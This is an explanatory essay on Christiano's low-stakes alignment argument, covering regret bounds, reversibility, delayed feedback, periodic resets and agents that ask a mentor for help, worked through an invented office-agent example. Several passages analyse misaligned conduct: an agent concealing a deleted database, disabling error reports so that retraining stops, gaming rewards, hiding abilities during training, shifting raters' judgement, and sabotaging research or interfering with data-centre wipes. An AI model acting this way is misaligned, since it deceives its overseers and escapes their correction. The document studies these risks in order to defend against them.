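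If all four are true, the system's total utility falls short of an aligned system's by at most:

O(ρk√T)

An aligned system here means one that is just as capable and does what people want. The regret is the gap between the two. The O leaves out a constant factor, so the regret is at most some fixed number times ρk√T.

If the system makes four times as many decisions, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining catches up. Christiano calls the setting "low-stakes" because the limit is informative only when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

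ρ depends on everything the system could do, however unlikely. An office agent with permission to delete the customer database has a high ρ even if it has never deleted anything. Better training doesn't lower ρ, but narrower permissions do. ρ also doesn't limit the worst outcome, because it concerns averages. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of losing €10 million counts as a loss of €10.

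With retraining, developers don't have to foresee every situation. If the company starts selling abroad, the agent may handle foreign orders badly at first, but training on those orders should improve it, and because the stakes are low, its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. The alternative is to give a model good motives that also hold in unfamiliar situations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested one way of doing this, an extra stage before a model's final training, and found that small amounts of conflicting data later on could override the motives. Most of the experiments used one simple setting, so they are weak evidence about other methods, but they help to explain why the argument relies on retraining.

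Christiano doesn't prove that online training works well enough. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. It has a proven √T limit on regret if the loss is convex, which roughly means that the loss is shaped like a single bowl, so every step downhill leads towards the lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't convex. Christiano argues that this should hold back an aligned model about as much as a misaligned one, but is open to changing this view if experiments show otherwise. Enoch Kang (2026) offers some encouraging evidence from practice in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, observing that simple online methods do better than existing guarantees suggest. Kang explains that the usual measure of regret also counts the randomness that training adds so that the model tries different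 things.

### Why the formula already includes repair

Christiano measures each decision by the expected utility if the system makes that decision and then behaves well ever after. This choice makes the losses add up neatly. Suppose there are only three decisions, with these invented values:

| Who makes the decisions | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| The aligned system makes all three | €100 |
| The agent makes the first and the aligned system the other two | €97 |
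| The agent makes the first two and the aligned system the last | €97 |
| The agent makes all three | €92 |

The agent's total regret is €8, the sum of the three steps down the table (3 + 0 + 5). At each step the agent makes one more of the decisions, so no step can be larger than ρ. Over T decisions the regret is therefore at most ρT, even if the agent never learns. Training on a correct objective makes these steps smaller, so the limit can fall from ρT to one that grows with √T.

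The definition of ρ also already allows for repair. If the office agent deletes the customer database, the loss from that decision is what the company would lose if the agent behaved well from then on, reporting the deletion at once and helping with the restore. That loss includes the outage and the administrator's time, but not the value of the database. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same quantity, the extra loss from one wrong action if an expert makes every later decision.

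If the agent hides the deletion instead, that is a further decision that does its own harm. Suppose the storage provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours and only the agent knows about the deletion. A report in the 47th hour would still save everything, so the agent's last decision to keep quiet causes the loss of the whole database. ρ has to be large enough to cover that decision, even though the deletion itself seemed to do little harm. The company can reduce ρ by making sure that somebody other than the agent would notice the deletion and start the restore.

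### Testing the three senses

The loss from a decision has three parts: the cost of repair, the harm that people suffer in the meantime, and whatever loss remains afterwards. The low-stakes premise limits their total to ρ. Each sense of "reversible" limits only some of the parts:

| Sense | Cost of repair | Harm in the meantime | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible in principle | No limit | No limit | None, if somebody carries out the repair |
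| Reversible at acceptable cost | Known limit | No limit | None, or an accepted equivalent |
| Reversed before harm | No limit | None | None |

The low-stakes argument needs more than reversibility in principle. If staff could rebuild the deleted customer database only by spending six months going through old emails, the deletion would be reversible in principle, but the salaries and lost orders could ruin the company.

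*Reversed before harm* is enough if the repair is cheap, because the cost of the repair is then the only loss. But the repair must also be reliable. If it comes in time in 99% of cases but the company loses €100,000 in the rest, the expected loss is still €1,000 per decision. The argument does not require every action to be reversible, however. An email with a spelling mistake cannot be unsent, and a €5 cancellation fee may not be recoverable, but neither undermines the argument if ρ is €25.

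*Reversible at acceptable cost* comes closest to what the low-stakes argument needs, because it already sets a limit in money. To meet the argument's premise, that limit has to include harm done before the repair and losses to people other than the principal. Christiano writes of "our" expected utility without settling whose interests count. If a company counts only its own losses, the formula doesn't limit the losses of anyone else.

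The acceptable cost of a mistake also depends on how fast the company retrains the agent. Suppose the agent makes 200 decisions a day and the company could bear a loss of €5,000 before retraining takes effect. If retraining takes one day, k is 200 and ρ can be at most €25. If it takes 14 days, k is 2,800 and ρ can be at most about €1.79. The company might be willing to pay €20 to repair a single mistake, but 2,800 such mistakes over the 14 days would cost it €56,000.

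The low-stakes argument needs a limit on loss, and reversibility is only one way to get it. Spending caps and narrow permissions also limit losses, even from actions that nobody can undo.

### The four office mistakes

With the €25 limit and some invented costs, the office agent's four mistakes come out like this:

| Mistake | Repair | Harm in the meantime | Loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
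| Wrong figures in a shared file, noticed within the hour | €10 | €5 | €0 | €15 |
| Cancelled hotel booking | €40 | €20 | €0 | €60 |
| Deleted customer database, with a backup | €200 | €800 | €0 | €1,000 |
| Price list emailed to the wrong client | €0 | €0 | €20,000 | €20,000 |

Only the file edit is within the limit, and only because somebody noticed it quickly. If a colleague had already used the wrong figures in a quotation and lost €3,000 on the sale, the edit would be far outside the limit.

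Most companies would call the hotel booking reversible at an acceptable cost, but 200 such mistakes in a day would cost €12,000. Capping the agent at ten cancellations a day would limit the loss from these mistakes before retraining to at most €600. Christiano's formula uses the same ρ for every decision, so it doesn't account for caps on the expensive ones.

The database case still costs 40 times the limit, even though the database can be fully restored. Sending the price list fails because the prices are current. Sending an out-of-date list would be just as irreversible, but it might cost nothing and so pass.

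These are the costs of four particular mistakes, but ρ has to cover the worst thing the agent could do with the same tools. For example, an agent that can email the wrong client can also email every competitor. The company probably has to restrict the agent to approved addresses or deny it access to confidential files before it can treat the agent's emails as low-stakes.

### How long the limit takes to become useful

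Now suppose the company has restricted its agent so that ρ is €10. The agent still makes 200 decisions a day, or 73,000 a year. Even if every decision were as bad as possible, the company would lose no more than ρT, or €730,000 in the first year. Christiano's formula is useful only when it gives a lower figure, which happens when k√T is less than T, that is, when T is greater than k².

If retraining takes one day, k² is 40,000 decisions, which the agent makes in 200 days. If it takes 14 days, k² is 7.84 million decisions, which take the agent about 107 years, or 196 times as long.

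A guarantee that starts after 107 years is useless in practice, but the formula is looser than necessary. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and Zhang, 2025) describes earlier work on feedback that always arrives late by the same number of decisions. In that setting, the regret for convex losses grows with √(kT) instead of k√T.

A method that Weinberger and Ordentlich published in 2002 shows why. It runs k separate copies of the learner, which take turns. The feedback on a copy's last decision arrives by its next turn, so the copy learns as if there were no delay. Each copy makes T/k decisions and has a regret of about √(T/k), so the total regret is about k × √(T/k) = √(kT). The method is inefficient because the copies don't share what they learn, and later methods use a single learner.

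With the tighter formula, the limit beats ρT as soon as T is greater than k, which takes exactly one round of retraining. The table compares the two formulas, leaving out constants:

| | Retraining takes 1 day | Retraining takes 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| k | 200 | 2,800 |
| Every decision as bad as possible for a year, ρT | €730,000 | €730,000 |
| Christiano's formula after a year, ρk√T | €540,000 | €7.57 million |
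| Tighter formula after a year, ρ√(kT) | €38,000 | €143,000 |
| Christiano's formula beats ρT after | 200 days | about 107 years |
| Tighter formula beats ρT after | 1 day | 14 days |

The amounts are useful only for comparison, since the missing constants could be large and neural networks don't have convex losses. But they show that slow retraining is expensive under either formula. They also show that the 107-year figure comes from a loose formula and is no reason to reject the argument.

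Neither formula limits when the losses happen. Suppose that retraining takes a day and the agent has lost only €10,000 by the end of the first year. It could then lose another €28,000 without exceeding the tighter limit, which is enough for it to make its next 2,800 decisions, or two weeks' worth, as badly as possible. Anyone who relies on either formula therefore has to be able to bear the losses whenever they come, even after a year of low losses.

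### Small losses that accumulate

Small permanent losses can add up to a serious one. An agent that wastes €1 on every decision costs the company €73,000 a year. Christiano describes a much worse case, in which safeguards make any big change take thousands of days, but the world can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand.

Accumulation alone doesn't defeat the argument, since the formula limits the sum of all the losses. If the objective counts each wasted euro, training will reduce the waste. The trouble comes when the people or programs that score the agent don't recognise a loss, because training then has no reason to reduce it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, allow for this with an extra term:

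O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ε′ is the share of decisions that the system still gets wrong after the best possible training on an imperfect objective. If ε′ is 1% and ρ is €10, the extra term is €7,300 every year. Its average per decision never shrinks, unlike that of the rest of the regret.

An objective is most likely to be imperfect when people find the work hard to judge. Anthropic's alignment researchers cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks, because flawed human judgement lets their errors go undetected. A wrong total in a spreadsheet, by contrast, is easy to catch.

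A series of small steps may do no harm until the last one, as when an agent deletes a backup and then the database itself. By Christiano's definition, the first deletion loses almost nothing, because an agent that behaved well from then on would make a new copy, but the second loses the whole database. A developer who tested only the first deletion would get a reassuring but wrong figure for ρ. The premise covers every situation the agent can reach, so this setting is not low-stakes.

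### Many copies of one agent

The regret formulas for convex losses don't assume independent mistakes, so they still hold when many copies of a model share an error, but k has to count every copy's decisions. If the company runs 50 copies of its agent and retrains them daily, k is 10,000 instead of 200, and the most it can lose before retraining rises from €2,000 to €100,000 (with ρ still at €10). Retraining also has to reach every copy, because any that keep running the old version will go on making the old mistake.

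Whether a setting counts as low-stakes also depends on whose losses are counted. If a fault in one model costs each of 10,000 companies €2,000 in a day, every company might reasonably call its own setting low-stakes. The total loss is €20 million, and only the model's developer is well placed to foresee it. Christiano's condition applies to all the AI systems in the world taken together, so a company that checks only its own agent has not checked whether the condition holds.

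A shared fault can also affect the scoring. Many developers use AI models to judge the output of other AI models. If the judge is a copy of the agent, it may miss the errors the agent makes, and the missed errors become part of ε′. Adding more copies of the judge won't help, but using a different model or a person might.

### Disclosures and false beliefs that surface late

The argument assumes that developers can score a decision soon after the system makes it, but the effects of disclosures and changes in people's beliefs often appear much later. A client may use a leaked price list in a negotiation six months later, and Air Canada admitted its chatbot's mistake nearly three months after Jake Moffatt's flights. With a three-month delay, an agent that makes 200 decisions a day would make about 18,000 before anyone started to retrain it.

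In theory, late feedback is less of a problem than one might expect if it affects only a few decisions. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives a single method whose regret for convex losses is roughly √(T + D), where D is the total delay across all T decisions. Suppose 1% of the office agent's decisions take 180 days to score and the rest take one day. With ρ at €10, the limit for the first year rises from about €38,000 to at most €64,000. If every decision took 180 days, the limit would be several times higher.

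However, this theory assumes that the learner can distinguish pending scores from final ones. A real training process may count a bad email as a success because nobody complained about it. The score is then wrong instead of late, and the loss belongs in the term that grows with T.

Christiano accepts that nobody can compute real utilities, since some of the relevant facts may not be known for years, and aims only to do as well as an aligned system in expectation. In practice, this means scoring a decision by its likely effects. For example, a reviewer who sees that the agent sent a price list to the wrong client can mark the email as a serious mistake the same day, without waiting for the client to use it.

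This is a good answer for mistakes that a reviewer can recognise. It doesn't help when a web search reveals a secret without the agent or the reviewer noticing, or when a false statement sounds right to everyone in the office. A false statement also becomes harder to correct the later it is discovered.

### Keeping the correction process intact

The argument also needs retraining to continue, and a limit on ρ doesn't guarantee that it will.

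Suppose the office agent changes a setting, and reports of its mistakes stop reaching the company that trains it. Christiano's definition values this decision as if the agent behaved well from then on. A well-behaved agent would either change the setting back or have no mistakes to report, so the decision appears almost harmless. But the real agent keeps making the same kinds of mistakes, and k grows by 200 every day until somebody notices. A developer could therefore keep ρ very low and still lose the protection that the low-stakes argument offers.

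An agent can also interfere with training without changing any settings. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists exploiting flaws in the reward, hiding abilities during training to avoid unwanted changes, and behaving differently once in use. If an agent behaves well whenever it can tell that a decision will count towards training, it will score well and retraining will have little to correct.

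The staff who rate the agent's work are part of the process too. If the agent talks to them every day, it may gradually change what they regard as a mistake. The objective would then differ from the one the company started with, even though no setting had changed and nobody had lied. Raters who never deal with the agent would be harder to influence.

Reversibility matters more for actions that affect the company's ability to correct the agent than for the agent's ordinary work. A company can afford to lose a few hotel fees for good, but if it permanently loses the ability to retrain its agent, all later mistakes go uncorrected. The logs, the training data and the power to switch the agent off should therefore be out of the agent's reach, even if everything else it does is easy to repair.

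### Whether low-stakes alignment is already solved

Some readers of Christiano's essay think the problem it sets out is largely solved. One later argued that existing techniques are good enough for low-stakes alignment, so the problem of finding a good objective is mostly solved too. Other optimists compare AI to bridges, which engineers improve by learning from collapses. They expect each model to be only a little more capable than the last, so that people can correct many failures along the way and use existing models to supervise new ones.

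One reply is that a misaligned model could do lasting damage without seizing control. If it helped design its successor, it could sabotage the safety research and pass on its goals. People would still be retraining their models on schedule, but with help from a system that was trying to make the training fail.

Others doubt that the objectives are good enough even now. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that pursue apparent success at a task. It attributes this mainly to poor reinforcement learning and does not treat it as deliberate sabotage. If that is right, the training rewards are at fault, and retraining more often with the same rewards would not fix the problem.

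Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* accepts that parts of alignment are proving easier than people feared. It also quotes alignment researcher Jan Leike's view that the work was still "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman. People can check most of what a weaker system does. When they can't check a system's actions, the premise that the objective judges its decisions correctly is much harder to meet.

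The stakes may also be rising. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives its author's impression that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Christiano's formula treats ρ as fixed. If people trust the office agent with more each year and ρ doubles annually, it will be eight times as high in the fourth year as in the first. By the end of the fourth year the agent will have made four times as many decisions as it had by the end of the first, which halves the limit on the average loss per decision for any given ρ. Because ρ will be eight times as high, the limit will still have quadrupled.

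The optimists may well be right about work that people can check quickly and fix easily, such as keeping figures up to date in a shared file. We can infer little from success there about an agent that can delete a live database, because its work is not low-stakes.

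## Resets and requests for help where errors cannot be undone

Christiano's low-stakes argument does not cover an agent that could do serious, permanent damage with one decision. For such agents, researchers have mainly proposed that developers confine the agent to an environment that they regularly reset, or that the agent ask someone who knows better before it takes an unfamiliar step.

### Why learning guarantees assume recoverable errors

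Most learning algorithms with a proven limit on regret try every kind of behaviour and keep what works, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. This is fine when errors don't last. For example, a program that forecasts one day's sales badly faces much the same problem the next day.

An agent's actions can change which situations it faces later. Researchers usually describe this with a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, note that most methods for exploring such processes assume that every state can be reached from every other, so that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They add that this assumption, which authors tend to present as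 a harmless technicality, rarely holds in practice. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot repair itself.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

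Suppose the agent earns 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, for 1,000 steps. It chooses the first action with probability p. If that action leads to Heaven, the agent loses (1 − p) × 1,000 on average, and if it leads to Hell, the agent loses p × 1,000. The two losses add to 1,000, so at least one is 500 or more, whatever p is. The loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the average loss per step never shrinks. Kosoy (2019) reaches the same conclusion in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* with a similar pair of environments.

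This is consistent with Christiano's formula. One decision is worth 1,000 here, so ρ is 1,000 and the formula's limit is more than the agent could lose in total.

An office agent would face a version of the problem if its storage provider added two undocumented commands, one that turned on permanent backups and one that erased the account. It could leave both alone, but an agent that never tries unfamiliar actions can't learn to use them.

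### How theorists avoid the problem

Theorists usually avoid Heaven or Hell by making one of three assumptions.

*Periodic resets* return the agent to its starting state. If the problem restarts every 10 steps, the agent may spend the first 10 in Hell, but it can then choose Heaven every time, so it loses 10 out of 1,000 instead of 500. Kosoy points out that this approach allows many fatal errors during training. That is reasonable in a faithful simulation but not in surgery.

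*Communicating environments* have a way from every state to every other. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how long the way back can be. Their *diameter*, D, is the average number of steps that the hardest journey between two states takes by the quickest route. With S states and A actions in each, their algorithm's regret after T steps is at most about:

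D × S × √(A × T)

This formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so a wrong turn loses at most about D in reward, and D plays much the same role as ρ in Christiano's formula. If the hardest journey takes 1,000 steps instead of 10, the limit is 100 times higher. If there is no way back, D is infinite and the formula gives no limit. Auer and colleagues also proved that in the worst case every algorithm's regret is at least about √(D × S × A × T), so a better algorithm could not remove the dependence on D.

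Some results also cover *weakly communicating* environments, which are slightly more general. These may include states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does, but it can still travel between all the others. A *multichain* environment may have several regions that the agent can never leave, such as Heaven and Hell. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) describes weakly communicating environments as among the most general that researchers have actively studied, and learning without any such structure as underexplored.

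*Forgiving regret* compares the agent with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. All actions are equally bad in Hell, so an agent that goes there makes no further errors by this measure, although it earns 1,000 less than it would have in Heaven.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how little this forgiving standard guarantees. It considers agents that are certain to approach the best performance still open to them in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep exploring, because something it hasn't tried might turn out to be better. Cohen and colleagues prove that, unless the agent can get near-perfect rewards forever, every event eventually either happens or moves beyond the agent's power to cause. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either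 destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that knows from the start which actions are dangerous, because it doesn't need to test them.

### A research agent in a data centre that its developers wipe

Developers can also build a reset instead of assuming one exists. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case for an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model in its own research. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

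One copy of the model, the *oracle*, discusses ideas with the company's researchers and cannot run code. Another copy works as an agent in a data centre with no outside connection. The researchers send the agent a question, and for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it may use the computers there freely. In that time it might do work that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then wipes the data centre.

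The company trains the model through debate. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, and a simulation of a human judge decides who wins. The safety case rests on four key claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play, so neither could gain much by changing strategy.
2. When both play that well, the model is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training while the model is in use keeps its error rate below a limit, ε.
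4. With an error rate of ε, the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The wipe supports the claim about unacceptable outcomes. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as a skilled enemy could make it. They argue that sabotaging a piece of research would take many bad actions, and that the agent is very unlikely to take enough of them before the wipe.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, ε is 1%, and sabotage needs at least 30 bad actions. The agent takes 10 bad actions on average. If the bad actions are independent, its chance of reaching 30 is about one in five million. Without the wipe, the agent could prepare a third of the sabotage in each of three runs.

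A deliberate saboteur, though, would choose when to make its errors. If ε limited only the average over ten runs, the agent could behave perfectly in nine and take 100 bad actions in the tenth. The company therefore needs a limit that holds within each run.

Buhl and colleagues give several other reasons for calling the setting low-stakes. The agent can affect the outside world only through what leaves the data centre, and training discourages any bad actions that the debates catch. The company asks only about subjects on which it expects human judges to have fewer systematic biases, and the model is not extremely superhuman. They also note that the wipe could fail if the agent interferes with it, or if separate runs follow the same plan without communicating, because the same model would produce that plan each time.

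### What the wipe cannot reach

The paper leaves the data centre before the wipe. If it contains a false result, the wipe does not correct it and may destroy the data that would have exposed the error, unless the company has already copied them.

Buhl and colleagues therefore check the paper more strictly than the agent's other actions. The company trains a version of the model to answer questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. It then holds n debates about the paper and uses the paper only if it passes them all. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate, independently of the others, its chance of passing five would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if the judge can't recognise the flaw, the paper may pass all five as easily as one. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the debates might miss true but subtly misleading statements. Judging the agent's individual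 actions inside the data centre reduces this risk only somewhat.

The wipe also doesn't erase the oracle's advice, because the researchers remember it. Buhl and colleagues leave the oracle to a separate argument, which would have to address persuasion, blackmail, misleading advice and researchers doing worse work because they rely on it too much. They expect most of their reasoning to apply to the oracle as well, but not the argument that errors cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome. The company would log and monitor the conversations, which could reveal bad advice but might not undo its influence.

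A reset also doesn't erase what the model has learned. Buhl and colleagues note that further training might make it capable of sabotage in fewer steps. If 12 bad actions were enough in the example instead of 30, the chance of sabotage in a single run would rise from one in five million to about 30%.

They do not think that current techniques are good enough to make the whole argument convincing, and they admit that the low-stakes claim "probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems". If a few errors are enough to cause a disaster, retraining cannot keep the error rate low enough, because it starts after the damage. They hope that earlier systems, used carefully, could do research that makes later ones safe. They also suggest generating many candidate actions and judging them before the agent takes any.

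### The danger of asking too rarely

An agent that can ask for help can solve Heaven or Hell with one question. Knowing when to ask is the hard part, because an agent that asks about everything saves no work.

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues call any irreparable harm a catastrophe and score each decision by its probability of avoiding one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of completing the whole run without a catastrophe.

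This standard is much stricter than a low average loss. Suppose an algorithm's risk per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of decisions the agent makes. If the risk is 1% for 10,000 decisions, it is 0.1% for a million, so the algorithm does well by the usual standard. But the chance of making all 10,000 decisions safely is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero, and the chance of making all million safely is smaller still.

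Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help falls to zero as T grows, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100% in the worst case. This is true even if the *mentor*, the person or system the agent asks, could have avoided a catastrophe with certainty.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks for help on 1,000 of its million decisions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess on about 900,000 decisions and gets about half of them wrong. If a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.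 If the agent asked more questions, the proof would use more sections.

### A guarantee for agents that ask

The agent can do much better if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. Roughly, this means that the agent could learn to predict the mentor's choices from examples if errors did no lasting harm. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm with two parts:

- The agent considers many policies that the mentor might be following, gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and usually acts on what remains.
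- It asks for help if its situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it now has in mind.

Learning the mentor's policy limits the number of errors, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each. As the time horizon T grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks for help both approach zero.

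An agent might avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so Plaut and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to agents that also have to earn rewards. The new guarantee covers multichain environments without resets. It compares the rewards that the agent and the mentor would each earn on their own paths, so any rewards the agent loses by ending up in Hell count as regret. Under their assumptions, the average regret and the rate of requests for help both fall to zero.

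The earlier limit on total risk makes this possible. Suppose that over 10,000 steps the agent has a 2% chance of making an irreversible mistake that the mentor would have avoided. At worst it loses the rewards from all 10,000 steps, so it loses 200 on average, or 0.02 per step. In longer runs the total risk is lower, so the average loss per step is also lower.

Kosoy had already proved a guarantee for agents that hand some decisions to an advisor, but only for a finite number of states. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. Under these assumptions, the agent can eventually do better than the advisor. Plaut and colleagues' agent may only match its mentor, but it can handle situations that never repeat exactly, as an office agent must.

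### What the guarantee assumes

The agent needs a competent mentor. If the mentor has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the guarantee allows the agent nearly the same chance. Plaut and colleagues say in the 2024 paper that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

Advice also has to transfer between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*. If s is the current situation and s′ is the one in which the mentor gave advice, they assume that:

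difference in risk from using the advice for s′ in s ≤ L × distance between s and s′

Here L is a fixed number. In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the system would have to represent the two spots as very different. Email has many such jumps, because two addresses that differ by one letter can belong to a client and a competitor.

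The agent must also measure these distances perfectly, which means always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is a major open problem. They also assume that the agent can observe everything relevant. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiment could not do this when their search did not show a second matching reservation.

The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the limit on the rate of requests shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants, an agent that makes 200 decisions a day would need this long before the limit fell to 10%:

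| Numbers needed to describe a situation, n | Decisions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50 days |
| 2 | 1 million | about 14 years |
| 5 | 1 trillion | about 14 million years |

These are worst-case limits, so a real agent might need far less help. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent examples at the start would improve the limits significantly. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

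A simpler version of the idea has worked in tests with language models. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, told agents built on 12 models to quit when they lacked confidence. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. However, the tests used simulated tools, and the agents had no mentor. An agent that quits halfway through moving a database could also leave it in a worse state than before.

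### Messages and private data

The four approaches ask very different things of an office agent that sends messages and handles private data:

| Approach | What it requires | If the agent emails the price list to the wrong client |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | The company can restore everything that the agent affects | A reset restores the company's computers, but the client still has the prices |
| Communicating environment | Every state has a way back | No action reliably makes the client forget the prices |
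| Forgiving regret | The agent does as well as it can from now on | The measure takes the leak as given |
| Asking for help | The agent recognises unfamiliar cases and the mentor knows what to do | The agent has to ask before it sends the email, and the mentor has to notice the wrong address |

Forgiving regret is especially unsuitable for private data. If an agent published every customer's records on its first day, it could not leak them again, so it would appear to make no privacy errors after that.

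Resets suit the part of the work that stays inside the company. The agent could analyse copies of customer records in a sealed workspace that the company deletes every evening. But somebody has to check each message before it leaves the company, as Buhl and colleagues do with the research paper.

An agent can ask for help before sending a message that might reveal private information, but it would also have to ask before an unfamiliar web search, since the search itself can reveal such information. The request for help can also disclose it. A mentor deciding whether an email about a customer's illness should go out may have to read about the illness, so the company has to choose a mentor who is allowed to see that information.
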